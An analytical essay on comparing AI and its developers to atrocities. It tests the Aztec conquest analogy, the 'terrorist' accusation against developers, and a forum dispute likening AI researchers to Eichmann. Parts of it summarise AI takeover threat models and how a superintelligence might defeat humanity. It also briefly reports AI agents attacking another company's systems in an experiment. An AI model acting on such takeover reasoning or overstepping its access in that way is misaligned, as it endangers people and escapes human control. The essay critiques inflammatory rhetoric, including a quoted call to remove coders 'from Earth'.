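# Comparisons of AI to historical atrocities: why they spread and what they do to policy debate

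## What an atrocity comparison claims and how to test one

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), an atrocity comparison is a claim that AI, its makers, its critics or a future with AI resembles a historical mass killing, a genocidal regime or a terrorist group. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compare people facing a far more intelligent machine to the Aztecs, who saw Spanish ships arrive and could not grasp the threat until far too late. In the same year, users of an online forum argued over whether AI researchers resemble Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps.

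Every such comparison has a *source* and a *target*. The source is a known historical case, such as the Spanish conquest of Mexico or Eichmann's career. The target is what the speaker wants to explain in the present, such as humanity's possible encounter with a superior machine or the conduct of people who work at the companies that train the most capable AI models. Someone who likens a living researcher to Eichmann accuses that person of taking part in mass murder. Yudkowsky and Soares, who use the conquest comparison, accuse nobody of being a conquistador, so a reader can think their comparison wrong without taking offence.

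### The danger behind the comparisons

Many of these comparisons concern extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about it in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Book Review* (2025), a long and mostly approving account of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, explains the reasoning. AI companies start with random numbers and adjust them automatically until the system performs well, rather than writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will pursue in unfamiliar circumstances. AI that helps design better AI might then lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Its aims would probably differ from human ones. It would not need people, because machines could do anything for it more efficiently, and it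 could use the matter and energy people live on for other purposes.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people tend to die "as a side effect" when a powerful system does not care about them. This danger involves no malice, so it is hard to explain by comparison to Nazis or terrorists, who wanted their victims dead.

People who take the danger seriously also disagree about how likely it is. Mowshowitz would put "probably" in front of "dies" in the book's title. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), counts herself among those who worry about superintelligence, yet finds the book's case incoherent. She thinks its biggest weakness is that the authors have not revised their beliefs as AI has changed. She also objects that their certainty depends on a sudden leap from subhuman to superhuman ability, which she says they discuss in two sentences. Yudkowsky replied that his arguments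 do not need the leap. Collier says many researchers expect several competing systems to grow more capable over years, with chances to catch the dangerous ones along the way. A comparison with a historical catastrophe has to be judged against this dispute, because it may make extinction vivid without answering doubts about the sudden leap.

### Relations and resemblances

Any two things resemble each other in some respect, so a test of comparisons needs a way to tell which respects matter. The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed one in *Structure-Mapping* (1983) that most researchers on analogy now accept in outline. She divides what people know about a thing into attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in "the sun is yellow", while a relation connects two or more, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". Someone who says that the atom is like the solar system means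 that the electron revolves around the nucleus as the planet revolves around the sun, not that the nucleus is yellow.

In Gentner's notation, an analogy maps the objects b₁, b₂ and so on in the source (which she calls the base) to the objects t₁, t₂ and so on in the target. It discards attributes of single objects, A(b₁), and keeps relations between objects, so R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).

Not all relations carry over equally well. The sun is more massive than the planet and also hotter than the planet, yet only the difference in mass has a place in the atom. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a system. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit constrain one another, so that a change in one forces a change in the others, while the difference in temperature stands alone. She calls the preference for connected relations *systematicity*. Her example of a causal system concerns heat, which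 physics teachers liken to water:

CAUSE { AND [ PUNCTURE(vessel), CONTAIN(vessel, water) ], FLOW-FROM(water, vessel) }

If a house replaces the vessel and heat replaces the water, the formula explains why a draughty house gets cold. The comparison would explain nothing if it were based only on vessels having lids and houses having roofs. Gentner uses the term *mere appearance* match for two things that share attributes but no relations, such as a sunflower and the sun. Such a match can look appealing but explains very little.

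Uniforms, slogans and salutes are attributes, and sharing them does not justify a comparison to an atrocity. Wickedness is also just an attribute if the speaker transfers it from one party to another without saying what anyone did to whom. A comparison is justified when the speaker can identify how the relation between particular groups of people led to the historical outcome, and can show the same causal chain, or its early links, in the present.

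People do not easily find analogies that rest on underlying relations alone. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino, who asked participants to make a persuasive analogy for situations that matched the plots of films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. The first atrocity that comes to mind is therefore a poor guide to which one fits best.

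An analogy can also yield predictions. When part of a causal chain matches, people fill in the rest, and Gentner calls the results *candidate inferences*. Each candidate still has to keep the same pairing of objects and be consistent with what people already know about the target. If the speaker has a practical goal, the inference should also be relevant to that goal.

A comparison that fails all three checks can still affect an argument because it is also *framing*, the choice of words and comparisons that makes some features of an issue stand out over others. An audience that has just heard Eichmann's name will think more about obedience and paperwork than about whether the researchers' work is going to kill anyone, the question the accusation depends on.

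### What a speaker can take from an atrocity

An atrocity has many features, so people who cite the same one may be making quite different comparisons. One speaker may mean only the scale of death, without implying a villain. Another may mean that someone intends to kill us. A third may mean the guilt of the participants, including clerks, engineers and suppliers who never touched a victim. Others may mean the helplessness of the victims, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they cite the Aztecs.

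A Holocaust comparison also implies a duty to resist. Kuzmina (2024), in *Dead-end of Argumentation*, examined 13 tweets and 8 press articles from 2022 and early 2023 that likened something to the Holocaust, on subjects from abortion to the war in Ukraine. Drawing on earlier work by the political scientist Michael Desch, she notes that the analogy carries the premise that anyone who stands by is an accomplice to genocide. The sample is too small to show how often speakers rely on that premise, but the premise explains why comparing something to the Holocaust feels different from comparing it to an earthquake that killed as many people, since nobody has a duty to fight an earthquake.

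A comparison can convey several of these meanings even when the speaker intends only one. Someone who says that superintelligence would be worse than the Holocaust may be referring only to the number of dead, while listeners hear an accusation of murder and a call to stop the murderers.

The target the speaker has in mind matters just as much. Four targets appear in arguments about AI, and they fit different parts of the source.

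If the extinction argument is right, a comparison aimed at the machine itself fits fairly well on scale and helplessness. It fits badly on intent, for the reason Soares gives, and a charge of guilt makes sense only if a machine can be morally responsible. The makers are the natural target for that charge, but they do not seek mass death, so an honest accusation would have to concern what they know about the risk and how much of it they impose on others. When the target is a user of AI, such as a terrorist group that wants help making a weapon, the intent is clear, and the open question is whether the AI adds much to what the group could do anyway. Critics of AI are also targets, since their opponents liken them to fanatics, and that comparison depends on a claim about how belief leads to conduct.

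Speakers often infer from the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone that the people building it are mass killers. That conclusion needs a further premise about what the builders believe and accept. A comparison with Nazi Germany tends to obscure the missing premise, because the organisers of the Nazi killings knew people would die and intended it.

### Reductio ad Hitlerum and Godwin's law

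The well-known phrase *reductio ad Hitlerum* offers a quick way to dismiss any comparison with the Nazis. The political philosopher Leo Strauss coined it in 1951 for the fallacy of rejecting an idea because Hitler or the Nazis held it. Nazi Germany campaigned against smoking, for example, and opponents of tobacco control have used that fact in their arguments. The historian of science Robert Proctor has speculated that such associations delayed effective measures against smoking by several decades.

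Kuzmina gives a purer example, a tweet about police violence. Its author noted that one of the first heads of Interpol, the international police organisation, was Reinhard Heydrich, an architect of the Holocaust. This is close to what Gentner calls mere appearance. The tweet connects the police to Heydrich through a biographical fact, which implies nothing about how officers behave today.

Strauss's fallacy, the reductio ad Hitlerum, is to argue that X is bad because Hitler favoured X. An argument does not commit this fallacy if it claims that a certain chain of command led ordinary officials to take part in murder and that a similar chain exists in some present organisation. That claim may well be false, but to show that it is, a critic has to examine both chains of command rather than just cite the fallacy.

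Godwin's law is weaker still as an objection, because it only describes how often Nazi comparisons occur. In 1990 Mike Godwin, an American lawyer, remarked that as an online discussion grows longer, the probability of a comparison with Hitler or the Nazis approaches 1. Internet users later added the rule that whoever mentions Hitler first loses the argument. Godwin has said that some Nazi comparisons are valid.

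### The Aztecs and the Spanish ships

The Aztec comparison is a good worked example because it is less heated than most and its history is well known. Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men. He allied with the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, entered the capital Tenochtitlan and seized the emperor Moctezuma. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. Smallpox reached the city that autumn. In May 1521 the Spaniards and their allies besieged the city, and the Aztecs surrendered on 13 August.

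Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to answer a common question: how exactly would a machine defeat us? Their reply is that the weaker side usually cannot say. Written in Gentner's manner, the chain they need is this:

CAUSE { AND [ OUTMATCH(Spanish, Aztecs), CANNOT-FORESEE(Aztecs, Spanish means) ], DEFEAT(Spanish, Aztecs) }

Replacing the Spanish with superintelligence and the Aztecs with humanity in the formula gives the conclusion the comparison is meant to support. Other parts of the history fit AI less well.

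| The conquest of Mexico | The AI case | Does it map? |
|---|---|---|
| Spaniards had ships, steel, horses and cannon new to the Aztecs | Superintelligence would have methods new to humans | Yes, if anyone builds it |
| Aztecs could not infer the danger from the sight of the ships | Humans cannot list the ways a smarter opponent might win | Yes |
| Smallpox killed a large share of the defenders | No natural counterpart | No |
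| Tlaxcalans and others supplied most of the soldiers | A superintelligence might need no human allies | Doubtful |
| Spaniards wanted gold, converts, tribute and labour | The system would be indifferent to people | No |
| The invaders came from overseas | Humans would build the system themselves | No |

The usual objection is that if smallpox, measles and typhus destroyed the societies of the Americas, Spanish superiority explains much less than the formula requires. But disease struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he already held power in Tenochtitlan before it arrived. The fullest reply comes from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the conquistador comparison before Yudkowsky and Soares did. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), he argued that a small force with a minuscule share of the world's resources, and only somewhat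 better technology and cunning than its opponents, can occasionally conquer a large region quickly. In a later post, *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, he wrote down in advance what he expected to conclude about the conquest and how confident he was in each forecast. For instance, he gave an 80 per cent chance to the conclusion that the Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics noticeably less well than the Spaniards understood Aztec ones.

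That rules out germs as the whole explanation, but the simple formula does not hold either, because Cortés lost the city in 1520 and took it for good only after smallpox had spread through it. The Aztecs also learned from seeing the Spaniards fight at close quarters and then beat them, which suggests that the failure of foresight did not last. Defenders of the comparison can answer that a superintelligence would leave no time to learn, but that answer relies on a theory about AI rather than on what happened in Mexico.

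Local allies raise a similar difficulty. Bentley and Ziegler argue, in a textbook passage reprinted for students in the American Historical Association's *What the Textbooks Have to Say*, that weapons alone do not explain the conquest and that divisions among the peoples of Mexico helped Cortés. In National Geographic's *The Aztecs, from empire to AI*, the historian Andrés Reséndez credits the Spaniards with one definite technical advantage, artillery, but they had to get it close to the city first, and the army that closed in included local allies. The Tlaxcalans, who fought alongside Cortés, benefited from the alliance. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* lists exemptions from tribute, somewhat better jobs, their own names and the right to bear arms. They could strike that bargain because Cortés needed soldiers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence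 would need nothing from people, in which case no group could make a similar bargain with it.

*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* considers a less one-sided case, in which rival AI systems compete for human support. The essay argues that Cortés relied on terror because he was not sure he would win, and that an AI with the same doubt might do so too, while one that could win easily would have no reason to be cruel. So the more the AI case resembles the real history, with its allies and massacres, the less it involves the overwhelming superiority that the book describes.

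The difference in motives matters most, because the book concludes that the outcome would be extinction. The Spaniards wanted subjects who could work and pay. Most of the Aztec population still died in the years after the conquest, from disease and the conditions the Spaniards imposed, but more than a million people in Mexico speak the Aztecs' language today. The conquest brought enslavement and death on an enormous scale, but not extinction. In other histories, the colonisers' attitude was closer to indifference. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a 2026 collection of historical analogies for superintelligence, includes the British colonisation of Australia. Aboriginal Australians also survived, although settlers took their land and treated their values and institutions as negligible.

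The comparison still supports a useful claim, though a narrower one than the book's title. The 2026 essay *AI Doomer Doublethink*, whose author thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, calls the Aztec example an "argument from ignorance". The label is fair if someone reasons that a machine will win because we cannot imagine how it would. But many people conclude that it won't win for the same reason, which is also an argument from ignorance. The Aztec example is a sound reply to them, because one case of a people failing to foresee how they would be defeated is enough to show that being unable to imagine a defeat does not rule it out.

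A single historical case cannot show how likely defeat is, whether anyone will build a superintelligence, or what it would want. Kokotajlo says his own examples are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. Mowshowitz makes the point about foresight using chess instead of an atrocity. A weak player can be sure of losing to a strong one without knowing which moves will beat them. If chess supports the conclusion equally well, the deaths at Tenochtitlan add emotion and a sense of scale but no further evidence.

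The last row of the table bears on policy. Humans can decline to build superintelligence, whereas the Aztecs had no say in whether the Spanish built their ships. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, with advanced chips gathered where international observers can monitor them. Collier reports that their proposal would forbid anyone to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without such monitoring, and that more mainstream safety organisations think it is unworkable and would ruin the world economy. The Spanish conquest of Mexico does not help to decide who is right.

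### Four questions for any comparison

The same procedure works for angrier comparisons, and it comes down to four questions.

1. What is the speaker comparing with what? "AI is like the Nazis" has no definite target until the speaker says whether it means the machine, its makers, someone who uses it as a weapon, or the people who argue about it.

2. Which relation, present in both cases, supports the conclusion? A useful check is to swap in a milder source with the same relation, as Mowshowitz does with chess, and see whether the argument gets any weaker.

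3. What does the comparison smuggle in? With the Aztecs it is extinction, which the source lacks. With Nazi sources it is more often intent, or the guilt of everyone who took part.

4. What would a listener who accepted the comparison go on to do? Supporting a treaty, resigning from a job and attacking a building are all ways to resist, and a speaker who invokes a duty to resist should be able to say which of them the comparison justifies.

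## Calling AI developers terrorists

A reader's comment on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #43*, which dates from the last week of October 2024, calls AI "the new Hitler" and the people who write and fund it terrorists. The Center is the American non-profit that published the 2023 warning about extinction from AI, but this issue covers milder subjects: a White House memorandum on AI and national security, forecasts about jobs, and two Nobel Prizes for work connected with AI.

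One comment shows the form of an argument and not how common it is. This one is useful because the commenter, who writes as a Jew and insists that the comparison is serious, gives reasons where most insults give none. The machine is Hitler, and its makers are a terrorist group about to unleash it. The reasoning about the makers runs like this:

1. AI developers admit that their work could cause human extinction.
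2. They carry on with it.
3. So they knowingly release a weapon of mass destruction.
4. So they are terrorists. **(This step fails.)**
5. So governments may hunt them as the United States hunted Osama bin Laden.

Step 1 is largely true. According to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he signed the 2023 warning. The Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. The commenter overstates a little by claiming that all developers have declared a high potential for extinction, because the 2023 warning gives no probability.

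Step 3 is weaker because it equates something that could kill everyone with something that will, and a hazard with a weapon. A chemical plant that might explode is not a chemical weapon, even if the explosion would kill as many people.

The commenter seems to have noticed the gap, because they also claim that the coders have planned for AI to escape control and have admitted this "in the Alignment papers". If that were true, step 4 would be much stronger. But alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Their papers describe how control might fail so that people can prevent it, which is not an admission of planning it.

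Step 5 would need its own argument even if the developers were terrorists. Most of the comment's practical advice concerns arrest. The commenter estimates that the hunt for bin Laden cost 3 trillion dollars and says that arresting AI coders would be cheap because we know where they all live. But the commenter also proposes that coders be banned from coding "or removed from Earth as well". American forces shot bin Laden dead without a trial, so comparing developers to him suggests killing them even where the commenter writes of justice. The remark about where coders live is also harder to dismiss since the attack on Altman's home.

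### What the law requires

Terrorism has no worldwide legal definition, contrary to the commenter's claim that AI counts as terrorism "by legal definition all around the world". The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, describes the term's meaning as still highly contentious. But the two formulations below, one American and one from the United Nations, both depend on what the offender is trying to achieve.

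The American definition is in section 2331 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Domestic terrorism consists of acts that are dangerous to human life, that violate federal or state criminal law, and that occur mainly inside the United States. The acts must also "appear to be intended" to do one of three things:

- intimidate or coerce a civilian population;
- influence government policy by intimidation or coercion;
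- affect the conduct of a government by mass destruction, assassination or kidnapping.

The definition of international terrorism lists the same aims. Training a powerful AI model is not in itself a crime in the United States, so it is already hard to show the criminal violation that the definition requires. The aims are the bigger obstacle because they would still have to be shown even if Congress outlawed the training.

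The words "appear to be intended" help the commenter somewhat, since they concern how conduct looks from outside. But people who train AI models look as if they are trying to build a very capable system and sell access to it, not to frighten anyone. Those who expect it might kill us describe that outcome with dread.

A cleverer version of the accusation would treat the companies' warnings as an attempt to influence government policy by intimidation. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that several experts think the two companies are using alarming rhetoric to set the terms of their own regulation. Under section 2331, however, the same acts must be dangerous to life and appear intended to intimidate. A speech about extinction may scare people but doesn't endanger them, and although training a model might, nobody does it to scare people.

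Section 2332, on the killing of Americans abroad, treats intent to kill separately from intent to terrorise. It covers both murder, which can carry the death penalty, and involuntary manslaughter, which carries at most three years in prison, so someone who never meant to kill can fall within the chapter on terrorism. But a prosecution can go ahead only if the Attorney General or a senior deputy certifies that the offence was meant to coerce, intimidate or retaliate against a government or a civilian population.

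The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1566* (2004) condemns criminal acts "committed with the intent to cause death or serious bodily injury", or the taking of hostages, where the purpose is to provoke terror, intimidate a population, or compel a government or international organisation to act or refrain from acting. To meet this description, a developer would have to intend to kill or seriously injure people, or take hostages, and do so in order to frighten or coerce somebody. The resolution also urged governments to finish a comprehensive convention on terrorism, which they had not yet agreed on.

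If a driver kills a child outside a school, what he intended and knew determines whether the act is terrorism, recklessness or negligence. If he steers into the children to terrify the town into changing a policy, he is a terrorist. If he speeds because he is late, sees the children, and knows he may hit one but hopes he won't, he is reckless. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious risk without a good enough reason. If he never notices warning signs that any careful driver would have seen, he is negligent.

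The word "knowingly" in step 3 obscures this difference. A driver who knows he will almost certainly kill someone comes close to intending it, and the law often treats him that way, but a driver who knows of a one-in-ten chance knows only that he is taking a risk. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than one in ten. He was admitting an enormous risk, but his estimate does not show that he expects everyone to die, let alone wants it.

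Recklessness is not always a lesser wrong than terrorism. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, far more than any terrorist group has caused. So a critic loses little by dropping the word "terrorist", but does have to show that the risk is real and that the developers' reasons for running it are not good enough, which the word had made it easy to skip. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, made a charge of this kind when he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". He says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners.

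### Cal Newport's accusation

Cal Newport, a Georgetown University computer scientist and well-known writer on technology and work, published his own accusation on 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he writes that employees of an American company say they are building what they believe to be "a weapon of mass destruction", and that they probably cannot prevent themselves from "accidentally deploying" it.

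That second phrase undermines the title, because nobody threatens to have an accident. In the posts Newport quotes, Hubinger and another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, express fear about what AI could do, and Hubinger adds that Anthropic has no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Newport also says the engineers declared they had no interest in stopping, but neither post contains such a declaration or describes AI as a weapon. Like the newsletter commenter, Newport describes a hazard as a weapon, and he then attributes the word to the developers.

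Newport's argument is better than his headline. Unlike the commenter, he does not believe in the extinction risk. He thinks Hubinger must really be talking about agents built on large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. Such an agent is an ordinary program that prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and repeats the process. Newport considers most of these agents harmless, but he worries about a narrow class with hacking tools and few restrictions, which companies leave running for days without supervision. He expects them to do real damage but doubts that they can become superintelligent on their own.

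Newport accuses AI developers of gambling with billions of lives, although he thinks those lives are safe. His June essay, *Dear AI Companies*, shows how he can hold both positions. In it, he imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their warnings, they must stop at once and try to stop everyone else. If they don't believe them, they are spreading fear for profit, which he calls equally monstrous. Because he condemns the companies in both cases, he doesn't have to say how likely extinction is.

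The first half of the dilemma rests on a sound principle, that we judge people partly by what they thought they were doing. A man who points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, believing it is loaded, has done wrong even if it is empty. But this principle only supports judging the person. It doesn't show that anyone is in danger, and a case for new laws has to rest on dangers that exist.

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport predicts "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". His main example is an OpenAI experiment in which agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He likens it to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He calls the conduct both reckless and negligent. "Reckless" fits his account better, since he thinks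 people who believe humanity's fate depends on a race come to care less about the damage they do along the way.

In the same essay, Newport makes an atrocity comparison when he says that the Anthropic employees were "absurdly implying" that they would risk "a digital holocaust" for their vision. He means extinction, which he regards as a fairy tale. The phrase therefore gets its force from an event he does not expect, and "disaster" would have served his argument just as well.

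His confidence about the technology is also open to question. He writes that superintelligence, if it is possible at all, is many key innovations away. The same week he published that, according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, less than two weeks after OpenAI started training it. A system can do that and still fall well short of superintelligence, but the result is a reason to be cautious about firm statements of what these companies cannot build.

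Newport's proposals are milder than his title. He wants the companies to stop racing to strengthen the one class of agents he fears, which he thinks would cost them almost no revenue, and he says he is not asking anyone to abandon AI research. He also endorses a public boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products and suggests that Congress might act next. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that week. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI, proposed the boycott. He too condemns the companies, but Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that Coxon exaggerates what AI is likely to do soon, yet gives a plausible picture of dangerous thinking inside two leading companies.

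A reader persuaded by Newport would cancel a subscription or write to a member of Congress. The newsletter commenter fully accepts the extinction risk, claims there is a plot to cause it, and describes the plotters to readers as a worldwide enemy whose members are easy to find.

### Whether disclosure is a threat or an excuse

Anthropic responded publicly that week, saying in a statement that it has always been open about both the huge benefits of AI and its unprecedented risks, and that it builds its models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Dnews included the statement in *Πώς θα μπορούσε η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να μας αφανίσει;*, a Greek explainer on the controversy. Anthropic also told reporters that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

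The implicit defence is that disclosing a risk is not a threat. Someone who makes a threat announces harm he is prepared to do, usually to get something he wants, whereas someone who gives a warning describes harm he hopes to avoid. If the public treats an admission of danger as a threat, companies also have a reason to hide the risks they discover. A reader of Newport's June essay brought up the fossil fuel companies, which knew that their business posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal it.

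That rebuts the word "threatened", but the charge of recklessness still stands. If the speeding driver shouts from his window that he may hit a child, he has threatened nobody, but he has shown that he knows the risk. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* sums up this reply. A columnist at Zeteo, a left-wing American outlet, calls it "capitalist nihilism" to keep developing a technology that one thinks might cause extinction, and credits Coxon with the moral rigour to stop.

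The Zeteo column also shows how easily this fair complaint turns back into an accusation of intent. It opens by claiming that Anthropic thinks an AI model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people. The basis for this claim is a draft bill, supported by the company, that would have regulators block a model above that toll. But setting a threshold for one kind of intervention does not permit harm below it.

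Developers who accept that they are running a risk need to justify it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the usual justification as a trap in which nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping would give the lead to whoever worries least. Newport's dilemma leaves out this possibility, that a company might believe its own warnings and also believe that its presence at the front makes disaster less likely. Newport rejects the excuse in an interview, Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), arguing that no accepted principle of product safety lets a firm release something harmful because another country is releasing it too.

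He is right about trucks, but the principle is less decisive if the rival's product would also kill the firm's customers, since withdrawing would then not protect them. That argument for taking part works only if the company is more careful than its rivals and does not speed them up by competing, and companies have an obvious interest in believing both. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

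AI developers have options between racing and giving up. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, an OpenAI spokesperson noted that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, so a developer can slow down alone, at least for a while. Anthropic also said in its statement that the world would benefit if the industry had a lawful and verifiable way to set its pace together. A company would probably want that only if it thought the present pace might be too fast. The newsletter commenter complained in 2024 that developers were doing all this "without the public being involved in their own destiny", and people can make that objection without calling anyone a terrorist.

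## Comparing AI researchers to Eichmann: a 2025 forum dispute

Cal Newport criticises AI companies from outside. In the summer of 2025 a harsher comparison came up on LessWrong, an online forum where people who fear extinction from AI and people who build AI answer each other directly. The quarrel began beneath MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), an essay in which Nate Soares urged people to say plainly what they believe about the danger. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

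Soares argued that timid proposals make listeners suspicious. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, asked AI companies for little more than annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it and the governor vetoed it anyway. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too mild to be believable, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than a yearly report. He admitted that the episode fits both explanations. His better evidence was the response to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, which is blunt about extinction. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it and five gave strong praise, though most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

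All this is about how to describe a danger, not whom to blame for it. In a footnote, Soares explained that by "cowardice" he meant what people say rather than their tone, and acknowledged that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash.

### Miller's case for stigma

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that people should not only be frank about the danger but also have the courage to call those who build, fund and defend advanced AI evil. His reasoning extends Soares's point about the bill. He wrote that humans morally judge people, not just abstract forces such as competition. If a parent says that someone is threatening their children but doesn't try to rally others against that person, everybody concludes that the threat wasn't real. By the same reasoning, he argued, people who say that AI companies are gambling with every child's life but stay friendly with their staff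 will not be believed.

Miller included most of the staff who do safety work at the companies. He wanted them to be shamed and ostracized, and later to have a path to redemption if they blew the whistle on their former employers. He cited the campaigns against slavery, vivisection and landmines as evidence that stigma works. He also argued that a ban on superintelligence would rely on police and soldiers to act against people with strong reasons to disobey, and he doubted that the police and soldiers would do so unless they already thought the ban was righteous.

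Several readers who shared Miller's fear disagreed with him. One proposed condemning the work rather than the researchers, arguing that people who have been called evil find it harder to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that a decade of polite persuasion had failed and that he meant to polarise people while there was still time.

Another reader argued that stigma works only late in a campaign. Social disapproval does seem to deter people from eating meat in parts of India where most people are already vegetarian, but where few are, calling meat-eaters evil makes onlookers choose a villain, and they may well choose the accuser. The same reader pointed out that much of the public takes extinction risk seriously because leading AI scientists and company heads, the people Miller wants to ostracise, have said it is real. Miller replied that most people are already worried but don't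 know they are the majority. His critic had in fact cited a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 12 per cent disagreed.

Miller's historical examples are weaker than they look, because the campaigns he cites mostly stigmatised a practice or a weapon. His critic noted that campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels targeted companies, chief executives and politicians but not researchers, so shaming researchers is largely untested. The critic also brought up the physicist Edward Teller, who championed the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists ostracised Teller for testimony that helped to cost Robert Oppenheimer his security clearance, not for his support of more powerful bombs.

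### How Eichmann entered the thread

Another commenter, not Miller, brought up Eichmann while the participants were arguing over whether "evil" describes a person's whole character or only some of their acts. This commenter wrote that Eichmann was apparently a good husband and father, and yet it seemed right to call him evil. Someone else wondered whether more than a tenth of the population, or perhaps one person in a hundred, would have done much the same in his place, in which case the word would apply to a great many people.

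Another commenter disputed this picture of Eichmann as an ordinary man by quoting several passages about him. One passage summarised the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of his "banality of evil" and described its social side as "careerism without moral evaluation of the consequences of one's work". The commenter added in brackets that this was rather reminiscent of something. When asked what they meant, they wrote that the phrase perfectly described the attitudes of many people at the leading AI companies.

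Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who does alignment research at OpenAI, called Nazi comparisons abhorrent. He wrote that Eichmann directed the killing of millions in the real world, "not in some hypothetical future one". Much of Barak's extended family had died in the Holocaust. He said the thread gave him no motivation to engage with people who held such views. He also doubted that shaming would work, and likened it to the tactics of the animal rights group PETA.

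Barak said that he took the danger very seriously, which was why he worked on alignment, and that he had preordered Soares and Yudkowsky's book.

One participant, who had missed the hint at first, thought its slyness made it worse. People can answer an open accusation, but those who learn later that they were compared to Nazis may fairly feel that the accuser was underhanded. Barak thanked the participant and said he was happy to have a constructive debate.

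### Two defences of the comparison

The boldest defence came from a participant who disliked Miller's methods. He wrote that if his own beliefs about the risk were even remotely correct, it was hard not to conclude that people now working at AI companies are committing the greatest atrocity in history. He asked Barak only to see how a sane person could think so, not to agree, and said that the employees he respected were those who treated their position as a momentous responsibility.

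Extinction would kill more people than any atrocity on record, so the scale of the claim follows from its premise. But "atrocity" also suggests something about the people who commit it, which the argument does not establish. Another participant worked on making Anthropic's models more capable because he believed that this reduced the risk of extinction on balance, though he put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25 per cent. If he is wrong, he will have contributed to an immense harm while trying to prevent it. His critics replied that good intentions do not cancel responsibility, and that someone who works hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud still owes something to the customers it robbed. Miller added that clever people in the AI industry cannot plead ignorance, because they have heard the arguments and their own chief executives have acknowledged the risk.

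Those replies are reasonable, and they support a charge of negligence or recklessness, but not a comparison with Eichmann, who knew the trains were taking people to be killed. A person could accept all of the atrocity argument and still think Eichmann is the wrong example.

The commenter who had dropped the hint defended it differently. They wrote that they were Jewish too, and that they found it absurd to suggest that nobody may compare Jewish people to Nazis. They called it "morally irresponsible in the extreme" to refuse to learn any lesson from the Holocaust that might ever apply to one's own behaviour. The principle is hard to fault, since a warning is of little use if it can only apply to other people. Whether Eichmann's career teaches this particular lesson, about ambitious people who don't think through what their work leads to, is a historical question.

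### Arendt's Eichmann and the historians' Eichmann

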